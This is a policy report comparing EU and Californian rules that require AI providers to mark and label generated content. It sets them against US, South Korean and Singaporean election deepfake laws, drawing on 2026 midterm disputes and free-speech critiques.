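# Mandatory Marking and Labelling of AI-Generated Content: What Deepfake and Election Laws Can and Cannot Supply

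## Marks, labels and who must apply them

Mandatory marking laws require companies that supply generative AI (software that produces images, audio, video or text on request) to build into its output a signal that the output is artificial. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed such a duty since 2 August 2026, and the California AI Transparency Act took effect the same day.

In the preceding years, legislators had passed laws on deepfakes (realistic but fake pictures or recordings of people and events), election deception and false information. Most of those laws deal with people who make or post deceptive content, such as a fake speech by a candidate or sexual images of a woman who never posed for them. But a company that runs an image generator may post nothing itself and rarely knows what its customers will do with a picture, and many of the pictures deceive nobody. Can legislators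 adapt rules written for people who post deceptive content to companies whose models generate content?

### Marks and labels

A mark is a machine-readable signal, in the content or attached to it, that AI made or altered the content. Someone scrolling past a marked photograph won't notice the mark, because only software can read it. A label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as a caption that says "made with AI".

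Under EU law, the company that supplies an AI system must mark the system's output, and whoever uses the system professionally to make a deepfake must label the result. The mark cannot replace the label because viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without any special tool, as the European Commission explains in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) makes the same distinction between "manifest" disclosures, which a person easily perceives, and "latent" ones, which are "present but not manifest".

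Marks become useful to ordinary viewers when someone turns them into labels. A social media platform can scan uploads for marks and show a notice wherever it finds one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) expressly foresee this use for the largest platforms. Without such a notice, a viewer has to suspect that a picture is AI-generated and then run a detector on it.

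### Three ways to record where content came from

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. Signed metadata adds a cryptographic signature. Under the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the software that creates an image records what it did, computes a hash of the image (a short code that changes if the image changes at all) and signs the record with a private key. Other software can then check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers and whether anyone has tampered with the image or the record. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives separate codes, for use in the record, for an image that a model made from scratch, a photograph that a model retouched, and edits by a human. The signature cannot establish that the picture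 is truthful, and C2PA concedes that anyone can remove the record.

A watermark sits inside the content, in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text, and people normally cannot perceive it. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, likewise distinguishes watermarks from metadata, which occupies a separate channel, so a watermark has no field to delete. Some watermarks only signal their presence, while others hold an identifier or a time stamp. For text, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes methods that bias the model's choice of each next word, leaving a statistical pattern for a detector to find. A detected watermark is evidence, subject to the detector's error rate, that a particular system produced the content, but it does not show what people did to the file afterwards.

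A provider can also keep the evidence on its own servers, by logging its outputs or storing a fingerprint of each one, a condensed digital description that WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) likens to a hash. When someone submits a suspect file, the provider looks for a match. Nobody can strip this evidence from the file because it is stored elsewhere. A match points to that provider's system, but the absence of a match rules out one provider at most, and the method requires the company to keep records of what its users made. In 2024 NIST noted that researchers had not yet studied the idea extensively. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for meeting the Article 50 duties, makes logs and fingerprints optional and describes them as insufficient on their own.

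The techniques can cover for one another. C2PA's "durable" credentials, for example, use a watermark or a fingerprint to find a stored copy of the signed record after someone has removed it from the file. For most content that can spread online, the Code calls for signed metadata and a watermark together. The IPTC, in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), considers C2PA's the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata. (The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the vocabulary that C2PA uses for its AI codes, so it is not a distant observer.)

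A missing mark does not prove that a human made the content. Someone may have stripped the mark, used a generator whose supplier never added one, or made the content before any duty existed. The rules also leave some content out. The EU Code exempts text under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from watermarking, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that California's disclosure duties cover images, video and audio but not text. The free detection tool that California requires of each large provider has to recognise only that provider's own output, so a clean result does not rule out other generators. Forensic detection judges unmarked content by its own features, but in June 2026 the Code's drafters did not consider such methods mature enough to meet the legal standard. C2PA's FAQ gives an answer beginning with "Maybe"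 to the question of whether people should distrust media without its credentials.

### From model developer to viewer

Several parties handle a generated clip before anyone watches it. NIST divides this process into creation, publication and consumption. The law divides it more finely, as illustrated by a hypothetical online advertisement in which a famous actor appears to praise a vitamin brand the actor has never heard of.

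A developer trains an AI model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters or weights) that turns a written request into video. A provider then offers the public an AI system built on the model, with an interface and, if the provider complies with the law, some means of marking. One company often does both jobs, but the EU's marking duty applies to systems, so a developer who releases only a model has no duty under Article 50. The European Commission still encourages such developers to build marking into the model so that companies that build systems on it can rely on that marking. A company that modifies somebody else's system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

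The advertising agency that uses the system to make the clip is a deployer under EU law because it decides to use the system and for what purpose, so it must label the clip. The vitamin company is not a deployer if it only ordered an advertisement and left the use of AI to the agency.

Private individuals acting for purely personal ends are not deployers, which is the biggest difference between the EU rules and older deepfake laws. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include people who make deepfakes and spread them on social media in a personal capacity. Other EU or national law may still apply to them. But Article 50 does not require a label from the person a deepfake law would typically pursue, so the clip carries only the provider's mark.

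If the platform that carries the advertisement only distributes what others made, it is not a deployer, and the AI Act does not oblige it to do anything with marks or labels, though the Commission "strongly" encourages it to preserve them. California goes further and, from January 2027, will forbid large platforms to knowingly strip standard provenance data where they can avoid it. The viewer has no duties and depends on everyone earlier in the chain for information. Even if the provider marks the clip perfectly, the mark will not reach the viewer if the platform's software discards it on upload.

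How much control a provider keeps over marking depends on how it delivers the product. A hosted system runs on the provider's own computers, so the user receives a file that is already marked. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and if the accompanying software adds the mark in a separate step, the user can delete that step. Signatures are also difficult to use with such models, because a signature is reliable only while its private key stays secret. The European Commission's Code makes an allowance for systems that run locally, where a provider may have no secure way to supply the key. Article 50 still applies to AI systems released as open source, but not to a free and open-source model that is not itself a system, and the model is the part that people download and build on.

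### Disclosure duties, takedown orders and safe harbours

Legislators who regulate AI providers can borrow three devices from earlier laws. One is a disclosure duty, which requires someone to say that content is artificial or altered. Deepfake statutes usually place this duty on the speaker. The new laws split it, requiring providers to mark content and, in the EU, deployers to label it.

A takedown order is a legal demand to remove or block content, made by a court, an official or, through a notice, the person harmed. It works against whoever holds the content. The maker of an image generator may have no copy of the picture and no power over the sites that show it, in which case an order to that company would not take the picture out of circulation. Marking does not replace takedown. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must process notices of illegal content, and the European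 Commission instructs them to ignore marks and labels when they decide whether the content is illegal, so a label on a deepfake should not affect how a service assesses a report that it is child sexual abuse material.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an actor who meets stated conditions. Lawyers apply the term to protections that have little in common:

- A safe harbour for labelled speech protects the speaker. Someone who posts a manipulated clip escapes liability if the clip carries the disclaimer that the statute prescribes.
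- A safe harbour for platforms protects a service that carries other people's content. The protection may be unconditional, or it may last only as long as the service removes unlawful material once it knows of it.
- A safe harbour for companies that follow an approved code protects a business that adopts a rulebook endorsed by the regulator.

The EU's Code of Practice is closest to the approved-code kind, but it is a weak example. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the Code as adequate, and companies that sign it may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. However, the Code's opening pages state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing gives a company an easier and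 more predictable way to make its case to the regulator, but the regulator can still find a breach.

### Deception and origin

Deepfake and election statutes apply to content because it deceives or does harm. The main change in the newer marking mandates is that they apply because AI produced the content. A legislative summary attached to a draft of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* includes an earlier definition of deepfakes, written for a state study of their effects: AI-made or AI-altered audio or visual content that "would falsely appear to be authentic or truthful" and that shows people saying or doing things they never did, without their consent. The Act's marking duty doesn't depend on false appearance or lack of consent. A large provider must put a latent disclosure into the images its system creates, whether they show a teapot or a senator taking a bribe.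 The European Commission writes that the EU's marking duty likewise concerns how content came about, not who created it.

The change has a practical reason. Whether a clip deceives depends on who sees it and what they expect, and the European Commission tells deployers to weigh both when they decide whether they have made a deepfake. A provider cannot do that at the moment of generation, when the same video might be a joke between friends or the start of a fraud, but it does know that its own system made the video. A marking mandate based on that fact matches the harm only loosely, since it covers harmless generated content such as the teapot and misses a genuine recording that someone has cut by hand to mislead. The EU has kept the older trigger for the deployer's visible label on images, audio and video, which is required only where the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

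## What election-period deepfake laws require

False appearance is also the central test in most US election deepfake laws. State legislatures began passing these laws in 2019, when Texas made it a crime to publish certain fake videos shortly before a vote and California gave candidates a right to sue over similar material. By August 2026, 29 states had such laws in effect, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures count in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked laws in two other states, California and Hawaii, and Congress had set no national standard.

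Other trackers give slightly different totals. The *Tracker* from Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, lists enacted bills in 33 states as of 15 June 2026, but that includes California, Hawaii and Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, counts 31. The number has grown quickly. After a court ruled against one of California's laws in October 2024, the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted only 20.

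Most of these states allow political deepfakes that carry a label. At least 28 require disclosures, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026), which uses the same National Conference data. Axios lists three states with outright bans (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas), and MultiState adds Oregon.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), or AB 2839, is useful to examine closely because it spells out nearly every element in the other laws. A federal judge has since struck it down on free-speech grounds. The table compares it with three US laws from before 2024, a second California law from 2024, and laws in South Korea and Singapore.

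| Law | Content | Who must comply, and state of mind | Window | Effect of a label | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | Video that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened | Anyone who creates it and causes its publication, with intent to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before the election | None | Criminal prosecution |
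| California AB 730 (2019) | Deceptive audio or visual media of a candidate | Anyone who distributes it with malice, meaning to hurt the candidate or deceive voters | 60 days before | Lifts the prohibition | Suit by the depicted candidate |
| Minnesota (2023) | Realistic fake recordings or images of a person | Anyone who knows or should know that it is fake and spreads it without consent, to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before (changed in 2024) | None | Prosecution; suits to stop distribution |
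| California AB 2839 (2024) | Deceptive audio or visual media of candidates, officials or voting equipment | Anyone who knowingly distributes it with malice | 120 days before, and for some content 60 days after | Protects satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Suits by recipients, candidates, committees and election officials |
| California AB 2355 (2024) | Political ads that a committee made or substantially altered with AI | Political committees | None | Compulsory | State campaign-finance regulator |
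| South Korea (2023 amendment) | AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality | Anyone who makes or spreads it for election campaigning | 90 days before | None inside the window; compulsory outside it | Criminal prosecution |
| Singapore (2024) | Realistic, digitally made or altered online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing what they did not | Anyone who publishes it | From the writ of election to the close of polls | None | Official orders; prosecution |

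### Content, targets and speakers

AB 2839 covers "materially deceptive" content, which is audio or visual media that someone has deliberately created or altered by digital means and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. Small edits that don't change the meaning, such as adjusting brightness or removing background noise, do not count.

A clip can meet this definition without any AI. For example, someone who splices a governor's sentences together in ordinary editing software has made materially deceptive content. Texas also dropped an AI requirement during drafting. An early version of its bill (Texas Legislature, 2019) covered only video "created with artificial intelligence", but the final text, quoted in TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024), omits those words, so a Texas prosecutor does not need to prove which software the defendant used. Singapore's law also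 covers manual editing. South Korea's law and California's AB 2355 apply only when AI is used, which makes them more similar to the new marking mandates.

The US statutes in the table do not cover written text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) explains that recordings and still images can be "powerful evidence of what truly took place". Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) that a candidate can rebut a false accusation but has a much harder time explaining away an event that voters believe they have watched. The Texas offence is narrower than this reasoning supports because it covers only video. It would not cover a fake like the audio recording that spread in Slovakia days before the 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to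 boast of having rigged the vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) cites that recording as an example of the danger.

Deception alone does not bring a clip under AB 2839. The clip must also have one of a few targets and be likely to cause a particular harm:

- A fake of a candidate must be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election.
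- A fake of an election official, a voting machine, a ballot or a polling site must be reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the outcome on false grounds.
- A fake of an elected official may do either, but for elected officials, as for election officials, the invented words or acts must have some connection with a California election.

California's 2019 law, AB 730, protected only candidates. The legislature extended protection beyond candidates in 2024 because it expected fakes that attack the voting process. Its findings cite the example of an election official "caught on tape" admitting that voting machines are not secure. California's harm test excludes fakes that flatter a candidate, unless they hurt a rival. Singapore's ban applies whether the clip makes the candidate look good or bad.

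AB 2839 applies to any "person, committee, or other entity" that distributes the content. It covers paid advertisements and any public communication about a candidate, voting or the count, including a private citizen's post on social media. AB 2355 is far narrower, applying only to political committees, which already have to register with the state and say who paid for their advertisements. The R Street Institute sees this familiarity as part of the appeal of disclosure laws, because campaigns can put a notice about AI next to the "paid for by" line they have printed for years.

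Statutes also differ in the act that triggers liability. AB 2839 applies to distribution. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, the same person must create the video and cause its publication, so merely passing on someone else's deepfake is not an offence. Minnesota makes it a crime to disseminate a fake or agree to do so, according to a summary by the Minnesota House of Representatives. None of these three laws applies to someone who makes a fake and shows it to nobody. South Korea's ban covers production, but only for election campaigning. Because it covers production at all, it seems more relevant to AI companies than the other laws.

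### Knowledge and intent

A distributor violates AB 2839 only if they act "with malice", which the statute defines as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The definition follows a rule the US Supreme Court set in 1964 for public officials who sue for defamation. It is meant to leave room for honest mistakes, so a voter who shares a convincing fake believing it is real has not acted with malice.

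The knowledge requirement protects people who share clips, but it does little for those who make them. Anyone who fabricates a video knows it is fake, so a comedian meets the requirement just as a fraudster does. AB 730 addressed this by also requiring that the distributor intend to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. AB 2839 does not require such intent, so parodists have to rely on a separate exemption. The judge who first blocked the law criticised its "awkwardly-phrased mens rea" (guilty state of mind), according to legal scholar Goldman's *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-“Political Deepfakes” Law (AB 2839) Because It’s Unconstitutional Censorship*.

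Texas law includes intent to deceive in its definition of a deepfake video. The prosecution must prove that intent, as well as an intent to injure a candidate or influence the election result. The statute has no exemption for satire, but a defendant can answer the charge by showing that the video was an obvious joke.

Minnesota has changed the mental state its law requires. The 2023 law applied to a person who knew or should have known that the item was a deepfake, a standard that can cover someone who was merely careless. State and Federal Communications' *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024) reports that from August 2024 the state required at least reckless disregard, which is close to California's standard. MultiState still finds some states that penalise distributors who should have known, and others that require proof of intent to deceive.

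Proving what someone knew is difficult, and AB 2839 makes it harder by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than most civil cases use. A court may treat removing a required label, or knowingly republishing the clip without it, as evidence of intent, but this helps plaintiffs only if the clip was labelled originally.

### The election window

AB 2839 applies for 120 days before any election in California. For fakes about election officials and voting equipment, it also applies for 60 days after the election, while officials count the votes and losing candidates may dispute the result.

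Legislators give two reasons for limiting these laws to election periods. The practical reason is that a fake released in the last days of a campaign may reach voters before anyone can debunk it, a risk that Public Citizen emphasises, whereas journalists and opponents have time to answer one that appears a year earlier. The constitutional reason is that a US law restricting political speech must be narrowly tailored to an important purpose, and the findings in AB 2839 stress that the law applies only "for a limited time before and after elections".

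California's limit of 120 days still left much of an election year covered. The state held a statewide primary on 2 June 2026 and a general election on 3 November, and two 120-day windows take up about two thirds of that year. The statute applies to "any election", so local contests held on other dates add to this. Texas restricts its offence to 30 days. MultiState finds 90-day windows most often, and South Korea also uses 90 days. Singapore has no fixed campaign calendar and ties its ban to the official start of an election, so in 2025 the ban lasted only from 15 April to 3 May.

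A window counted back from election day also works poorly when many people vote weeks early, because a fake can mislead them before the window opens. To address this, Minnesota's legislature in 2024 replaced the 90 days before an election with two other periods, the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period that begins when absentee voting opens. Texas has kept its original 30-day window. *H.B. No. 401* would have removed the time limit, but Public Citizen lists the bill as having failed in June 2025.

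### Labels and exemptions

These laws use labels in two ways. AB 2355 requires committees to include one, while AB 730 creates a safe harbour for distributors who add a notice that the clip has been manipulated. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* finds a similar exception in most of the 28 state laws that existed in January 2026.

Labelling appeals to legislators because viewers can still see the clip, while the notice removes the false impression that made it harmful. Weissman conceded that disclosure is an imperfect remedy but called it the least restrictive one available. The argument assumes that viewers read labels and act on them. Minnesota and Texas do not accept a clear label as a defence, and in South Korea a labelled deepfake is still illegal within 90 days of the vote.

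AB 2839 is stricter than a labelling law, though news coverage often described it as one. A label expressly protects only satire or parody and candidates who post fakes of themselves. It does not expressly protect an attack advertisement that shows an opponent taking an invented bribe, although the maker could argue that a prominent label stops the clip from appearing authentic to a reasonable person. The R Street Institute describes the bill as a shift from disclosure towards general prohibition.

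The law specifies the label's wording, format and language. A satirical video must carry the label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", and a candidate's deepfake of himself or herself needs a shorter version. The label must stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. An audio clip needs a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and also every two minutes if it runs longer than two minutes. If the advertisement is in Spanish, the label must be too.

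Rules like these stop an advertiser from hiding the notice in tiny print, but they can also make the notice so large that it overwhelms the work. Christopher Kohls, a commentator who sued to block AB 2839 after making a parody video of Kamala Harris, showed that the required text would fill the video's entire frame. Weissman singled out the font rule as setting the law apart from the roughly 20 state laws built on the same idea.

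A label's wording also affects what viewers learn from it. The word "manipulated" warns them that the scene is false. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, AB 2355 prescribes "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". That wording discloses the tool and leaves viewers to judge whether the scene took place. A provider could attach the AB 2355 notice automatically to everything its system makes, but it could not label something "manipulated" without knowing whether the user had changed anything that matters.

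Colorado has gone furthest towards requiring a machine-readable record. MultiState reports that the metadata of a political deepfake there must contain the disclosure, the identity of the tool, and the date and time of creation. California now requires AI providers to embed much of the same information in their systems' output. But Colorado places the duty on the person behind the communication, who may have a strong incentive to omit the record, whereas a provider can add it automatically when its system creates the file.

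Most states exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire. California's AB 730 exempted satire and parody without conditions. AB 2839 exempted them only if they were labelled, which was the change that hurt parodists most. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) attributes the rulings against California and Hawaii to a failure to exempt satire. This is a little too simple for California, whose law did exempt labelled satire.

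The exemptions for news let journalists show a deepfake in order to expose it. Under AB 2839, a broadcaster may include a deepfake in a genuine news programme, and a newspaper or magazine may publish one, if they clearly tell the audience that the events did not happen. Federal law forbids stations to censor some candidates' advertisements, so AB 2839 has a separate rule for paid advertising. It exempts a station that had to run the advertisement, or one that gave the buyer its rules on deepfakes. It also exempts any "interactive computer service", a federal term that covers social media platforms and other online services. These exemptions leave liability with whoever decided to spread the deceptive message.

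### Suits and penalties

AB 2839 allows "a recipient" of the deceptive content to sue, which includes anyone who sees or hears it, along with candidates, campaign committees and election officials. AB 730 had given this right only to the candidate whose voice or likeness appeared in the clip. That rule no longer worked once the legislature covered fake ballots and voting machines, since some of the prohibited content shows no person. Letting recipients sue also reflects the idea that the voter is a victim of the deception.

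The statute also lets political opponents sue. Goldman reports that the Harris parody drew more than 100 million views after Elon Musk shared it, and under the statute a viewer who disliked its politics had the same right to sue as one who was fooled by it. Goldman warns that partisans will exploit any law against political misinformation. Other states put tighter limits on who can enforce their laws. In Maryland only the state can do so, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, while in most states the depicted candidate can sue the advertisement's sponsor.

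A quick court order is more useful than damages in these cases, because damages awarded after an election cannot change how people voted. AB 2839 lets plaintiffs ask for a court order against further distribution and gives such cases priority on the court's calendar. It also provides for damages and lawyers' fees, but it creates no crime. In Minnesota, prosecutors, the depicted person and an injured candidate can seek an order even against someone they reasonably believe is "about to violate" the law, according to the statutory text in FindLaw's *Use of deep fake technology to influence an election*. A court could therefore stop a clip before anyone had seen it, which is a serious step when the clip is political speech.

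Criminal penalties vary widely. The Texas offence is a Class A misdemeanor, which can bring up to a year in jail, while South Korea's law allows up to seven years in prison. In 2024, Minnesota added a rule that a candidate who breaks the law can forfeit the nomination or the office. Fines mean little to a campaign with millions to spend, so forfeiture may be a stronger deterrent, but it has no equivalent for a software company.

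### Enforcement through the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm campaign tested these laws on far more advertisements than any earlier election. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, which they blame on the patchwork of state laws. An unlabelled ad may be legal if it runs in a state without a law, appears outside the period the law covers or looks too unrealistic to deceive anyone. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, later raised the total to 220 ads and $137 million through 11 October, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026).

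In New York, however, a law requiring disclosure was in force. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released a 43-second video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani walk through a park and discuss themselves in unflattering terms. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that small text on the screen says who paid for the video but nothing in it mentions AI. The campaign had evidently followed the familiar rule about naming the sponsor but left out the new notice. In August, the state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's AI-made advertisements, as both Goldin and Hughes (2026), in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, report.

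The Texas statute came up in the race for lieutenant governor. Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent, posted AI-generated videos of his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin. In one, set at a football game, she wears a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a complaint with the Travis County sheriff on 19 September. The statute's 30-day window before the 3 November election did not open until 4 October, but Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting on 19 October, which would make the window open on the day she complained. A spokesman for Patrick called the videos "an obvious parody" and said the campaign had published nothing inside the window, according to *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026). The posts disappeared the next day. Goodwin's campaign took this as an admission of guilt, though it could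 equally have been a way to end an awkward story.

Elsewhere, candidates relied on lawyers' letters. Walker describes one sent to Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, about an AI-generated clip in which his Democratic challenger, Rebecca Cooke, appears to promise to take advantage of corruption. Van Orden replied with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". A Democratic candidate in North Carolina sent a similar letter to a state senator, although the state has no law against AI in campaign advertising.

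Goldin, Leggio and Walker, writing between late September and early October, report complaints and threats in these disputes but no fine, conviction or court order. The threat of a case may sometimes be enough, as the disappearance of Patrick's posts suggests, but the duck video suggests that some politicians are not much afraid of it. The Blakeman, Patrick and Van Orden videos all came openly from a candidate or a campaign and named or showed a recognisable opponent, so anonymity did not cause the difficulty. The Texas dispute was about how to count the 30 days and whether the video was a joke. Those questions would be even harder for a company that did not know who would publish the clip or when.

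### Speaker, target and date

Some of this drafting can move to AI companies without much trouble. AB 2839's exclusion of minor edits needs only a comparison between two versions of a file. A 2026 bill to amend California's AI Transparency Act contained a similar list, including brightness, contrast and background noise, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Rules on the size, duration and language of a label can also apply to software. Most of the other elements depend on facts that do not yet exist, or that the provider cannot see, when its system generates a clip:

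- A known speaker: malice, intent to deceive or influence a vote, status as a political committee, the exemptions for satire and news, and the forfeiture of office all depend on who distributes the clip and why. A test based on knowledge alone would catch all of a provider's output, harmless or not.
- A known target: the list of protected people, the likely harm to a candidate, the absence of consent and the depicted person's right to sue all require someone to identify the subject. A provider that runs its own service can block requests that name a president. It is much less likely to recognise a candidate for a Californian school board in a photograph that a user uploads without a name.
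- A known date: the election window, its extension after the vote and the priority that courts give to urgent cases all depend on a particular election. The provider knows when its system made the clip, but a user can generate a video in May and post it in October, or post it in another country where the campaign has already begun.

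## Four views on extending these laws to AI model outputs

A provider cannot know who will publish a clip, whom it will hurt or when. Supporters of marking mandates answer that nobody needs to know this if the provider marks everything its system makes. Free-speech groups would rather have liability depend on those facts and punish particular harmful uses, whatever software people used. Three computer scientists do not oppose marking itself but object that nobody outside the companies can check how well it works. Other critics would exempt the developers of open-weight models and put more effort into authenticating real photographs.

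### Marking at the source

EU legislators make the case for marking in the preamble to the AI Act, which a 2025 committee analysis for the California Legislature reproduces. They reason that AI systems can produce large quantities of content that people struggle to tell from human work. They expect fraud, impersonation and "manipulation at scale" to follow, and conclude that providers should build marking into their systems.

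To enforce an election deepfake law, somebody has to find each video, identify the person who posted it and prove what that person knew. A provider, by contrast, can program its system once to embed a mark in every file it generates. As passed in 2024, California's Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, which gives officials a short list of companies to monitor instead of millions of accounts.

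Marking also spares officials from judging what is true. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, says "the goal isn't to tell people what to believe" in his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) (the date in the title is a day early). He calls the embedded record a "nutrition list", according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). Like a nutrition list, the mark on a fake campaign speech gives information without a recommendation. It shows only that a certain system made the file.

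In a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature, committee staff describe the policy more bluntly as a plan to label all AI content "fake", label much real content "real" and display the labels prominently online. Unlike the entries in a nutrition list, "fake" is a verdict, and it doesn't suit content such as a generated picture of a teapot.

Eddan Katz, who handles policy at the verification start-up Encypher, makes a technical argument for acting early. Software can record what it does as it creates content, so others can check for the record instead of searching for traces of AI afterwards. The record does not become harder to read as generators become more realistic. Encypher stands to gain from the law because its business is checking such records.

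European officials appeal to the audience's rights. The Commission's announcement of its Code, quoted by the picture-agency association CEPIC in *Commission publishes code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, says "Europeans have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. Malta's data protection authority repeats the reasoning in IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, saying that people who recognise AI content are harder to deceive and manipulate. Marking may also help protect trust in information generally. Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* warns that audiences who can't tell authentic media from synthetic may lose that trust, on which democracy and financial systems depend. Most older deepfake laws protect the person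 depicted or the integrity of a vote, whereas this argument would justify a mark even where nobody has a complaint.

Companies also benefit from marking rules. The European Commission offers those that sign its Code a "predictable and legally certain pathway" to compliance. David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group that sponsored the 2025 extension of California's Act, expects the rules to bring stability to the AI industry and create work for new verification firms. The European and Californian rules are also similar enough for a provider to plan for both at once. Kalina Bontcheva, who chairs the Code's working group on marking, and her vice-chairs, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, said that California's law had been instrumental in negotiating the European rules. By contrast, a campaign that advertises across the United States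 has to follow deepfake laws that differ from state to state.

These supporters acknowledge the limits of marking. Senator Josh Becker's office concedes that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud, and presents marks as one more tool for voters and journalists. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped draft the Act, told legislators that the technology was still in development. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha nonetheless calls the law "a landmark victory for digital safety and consumer trust".

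They also disagree about visible labels. Becker worries that viewers will assume unlabelled pictures are real and distrust labelled ones, whether or not they are right to. The June 2026 version of his amending bill, SB 1000, therefore dropped the requirement that providers offer users a visible label but kept the hidden mark. CITED objected that a visible label is the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from.

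### Punishing harmful uses

In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), the American free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression) argues that liability belongs to the person who breaks the law, not to the tool they use. It says fraud is still fraud "whether you use a pen or a keyboard". On this view, existing laws already cover most harmful uses of AI. Someone who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud, someone who fabricates a damaging video may be liable for defamation, and a company that uses a singer's face in an advertisement without permission may be liable for appropriating it.

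In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman (2026), advised Kentucky legislators to start from such laws because they don't mention any technology. He argued that this makes them easier to apply as AI changes and more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

Older laws also require proof of harm. Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) develops this point on behalf of Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, and two other plaintiffs. A fraud victim normally has to show that the lie mattered, that they relied on it and that it injured them. Defamation law protects reputation, and only someone harmed by the falsehood can sue. AB 2839 required neither an actual injury nor an injured plaintiff.

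Kohls's lawyers argue that a power to punish falsehood without such proof would have no clear limit. They say a state that may forbid false portrayals of candidates because they harm society could forbid false statements about a pandemic or religion for the same reason. They compare AB 2839 to the Sedition Act of 1798, in which the party in power made it a crime to publish falsehoods about the government. They also object that AB 2839 was not neutral, because it did not cover fakes that flattered a candidate.

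A duty to mark AI output does not punish false statements or favor any side, so these arguments do not apply to it. Critics object to marking because it compels speech. Kohls's lawyers argue that the state may not force speakers to add even a purely factual statement to their message. They quote a Supreme Court example of a law that would require anyone soliciting support for an incumbent to state that politician's recent travel costs every time. Even if every figure were accurate, the speaker would still be delivering a message chosen by the government.

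FIRE applies this reasoning to hidden marks. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* describes the group's testimony against Washington's HB 1170, which, like California's Act, required providers to embed a hidden disclosure and offer a tool to detect it. FIRE argues that compelled speech is generally unconstitutional, whether the state compels an opinion, a fact "or even just metadata". It also argues that a legislature must aim a speech rule at a particular problem, whereas the Washington bill covered nearly all AI-generated images, video and audio. Supporters of marking see that breadth as a strength because it keeps officials out of disputes about content, but FIRE thinks it shows that the legislature had no specific harm in mind. FIRE makes the same objection to mandatory watermarks on AI artwork.

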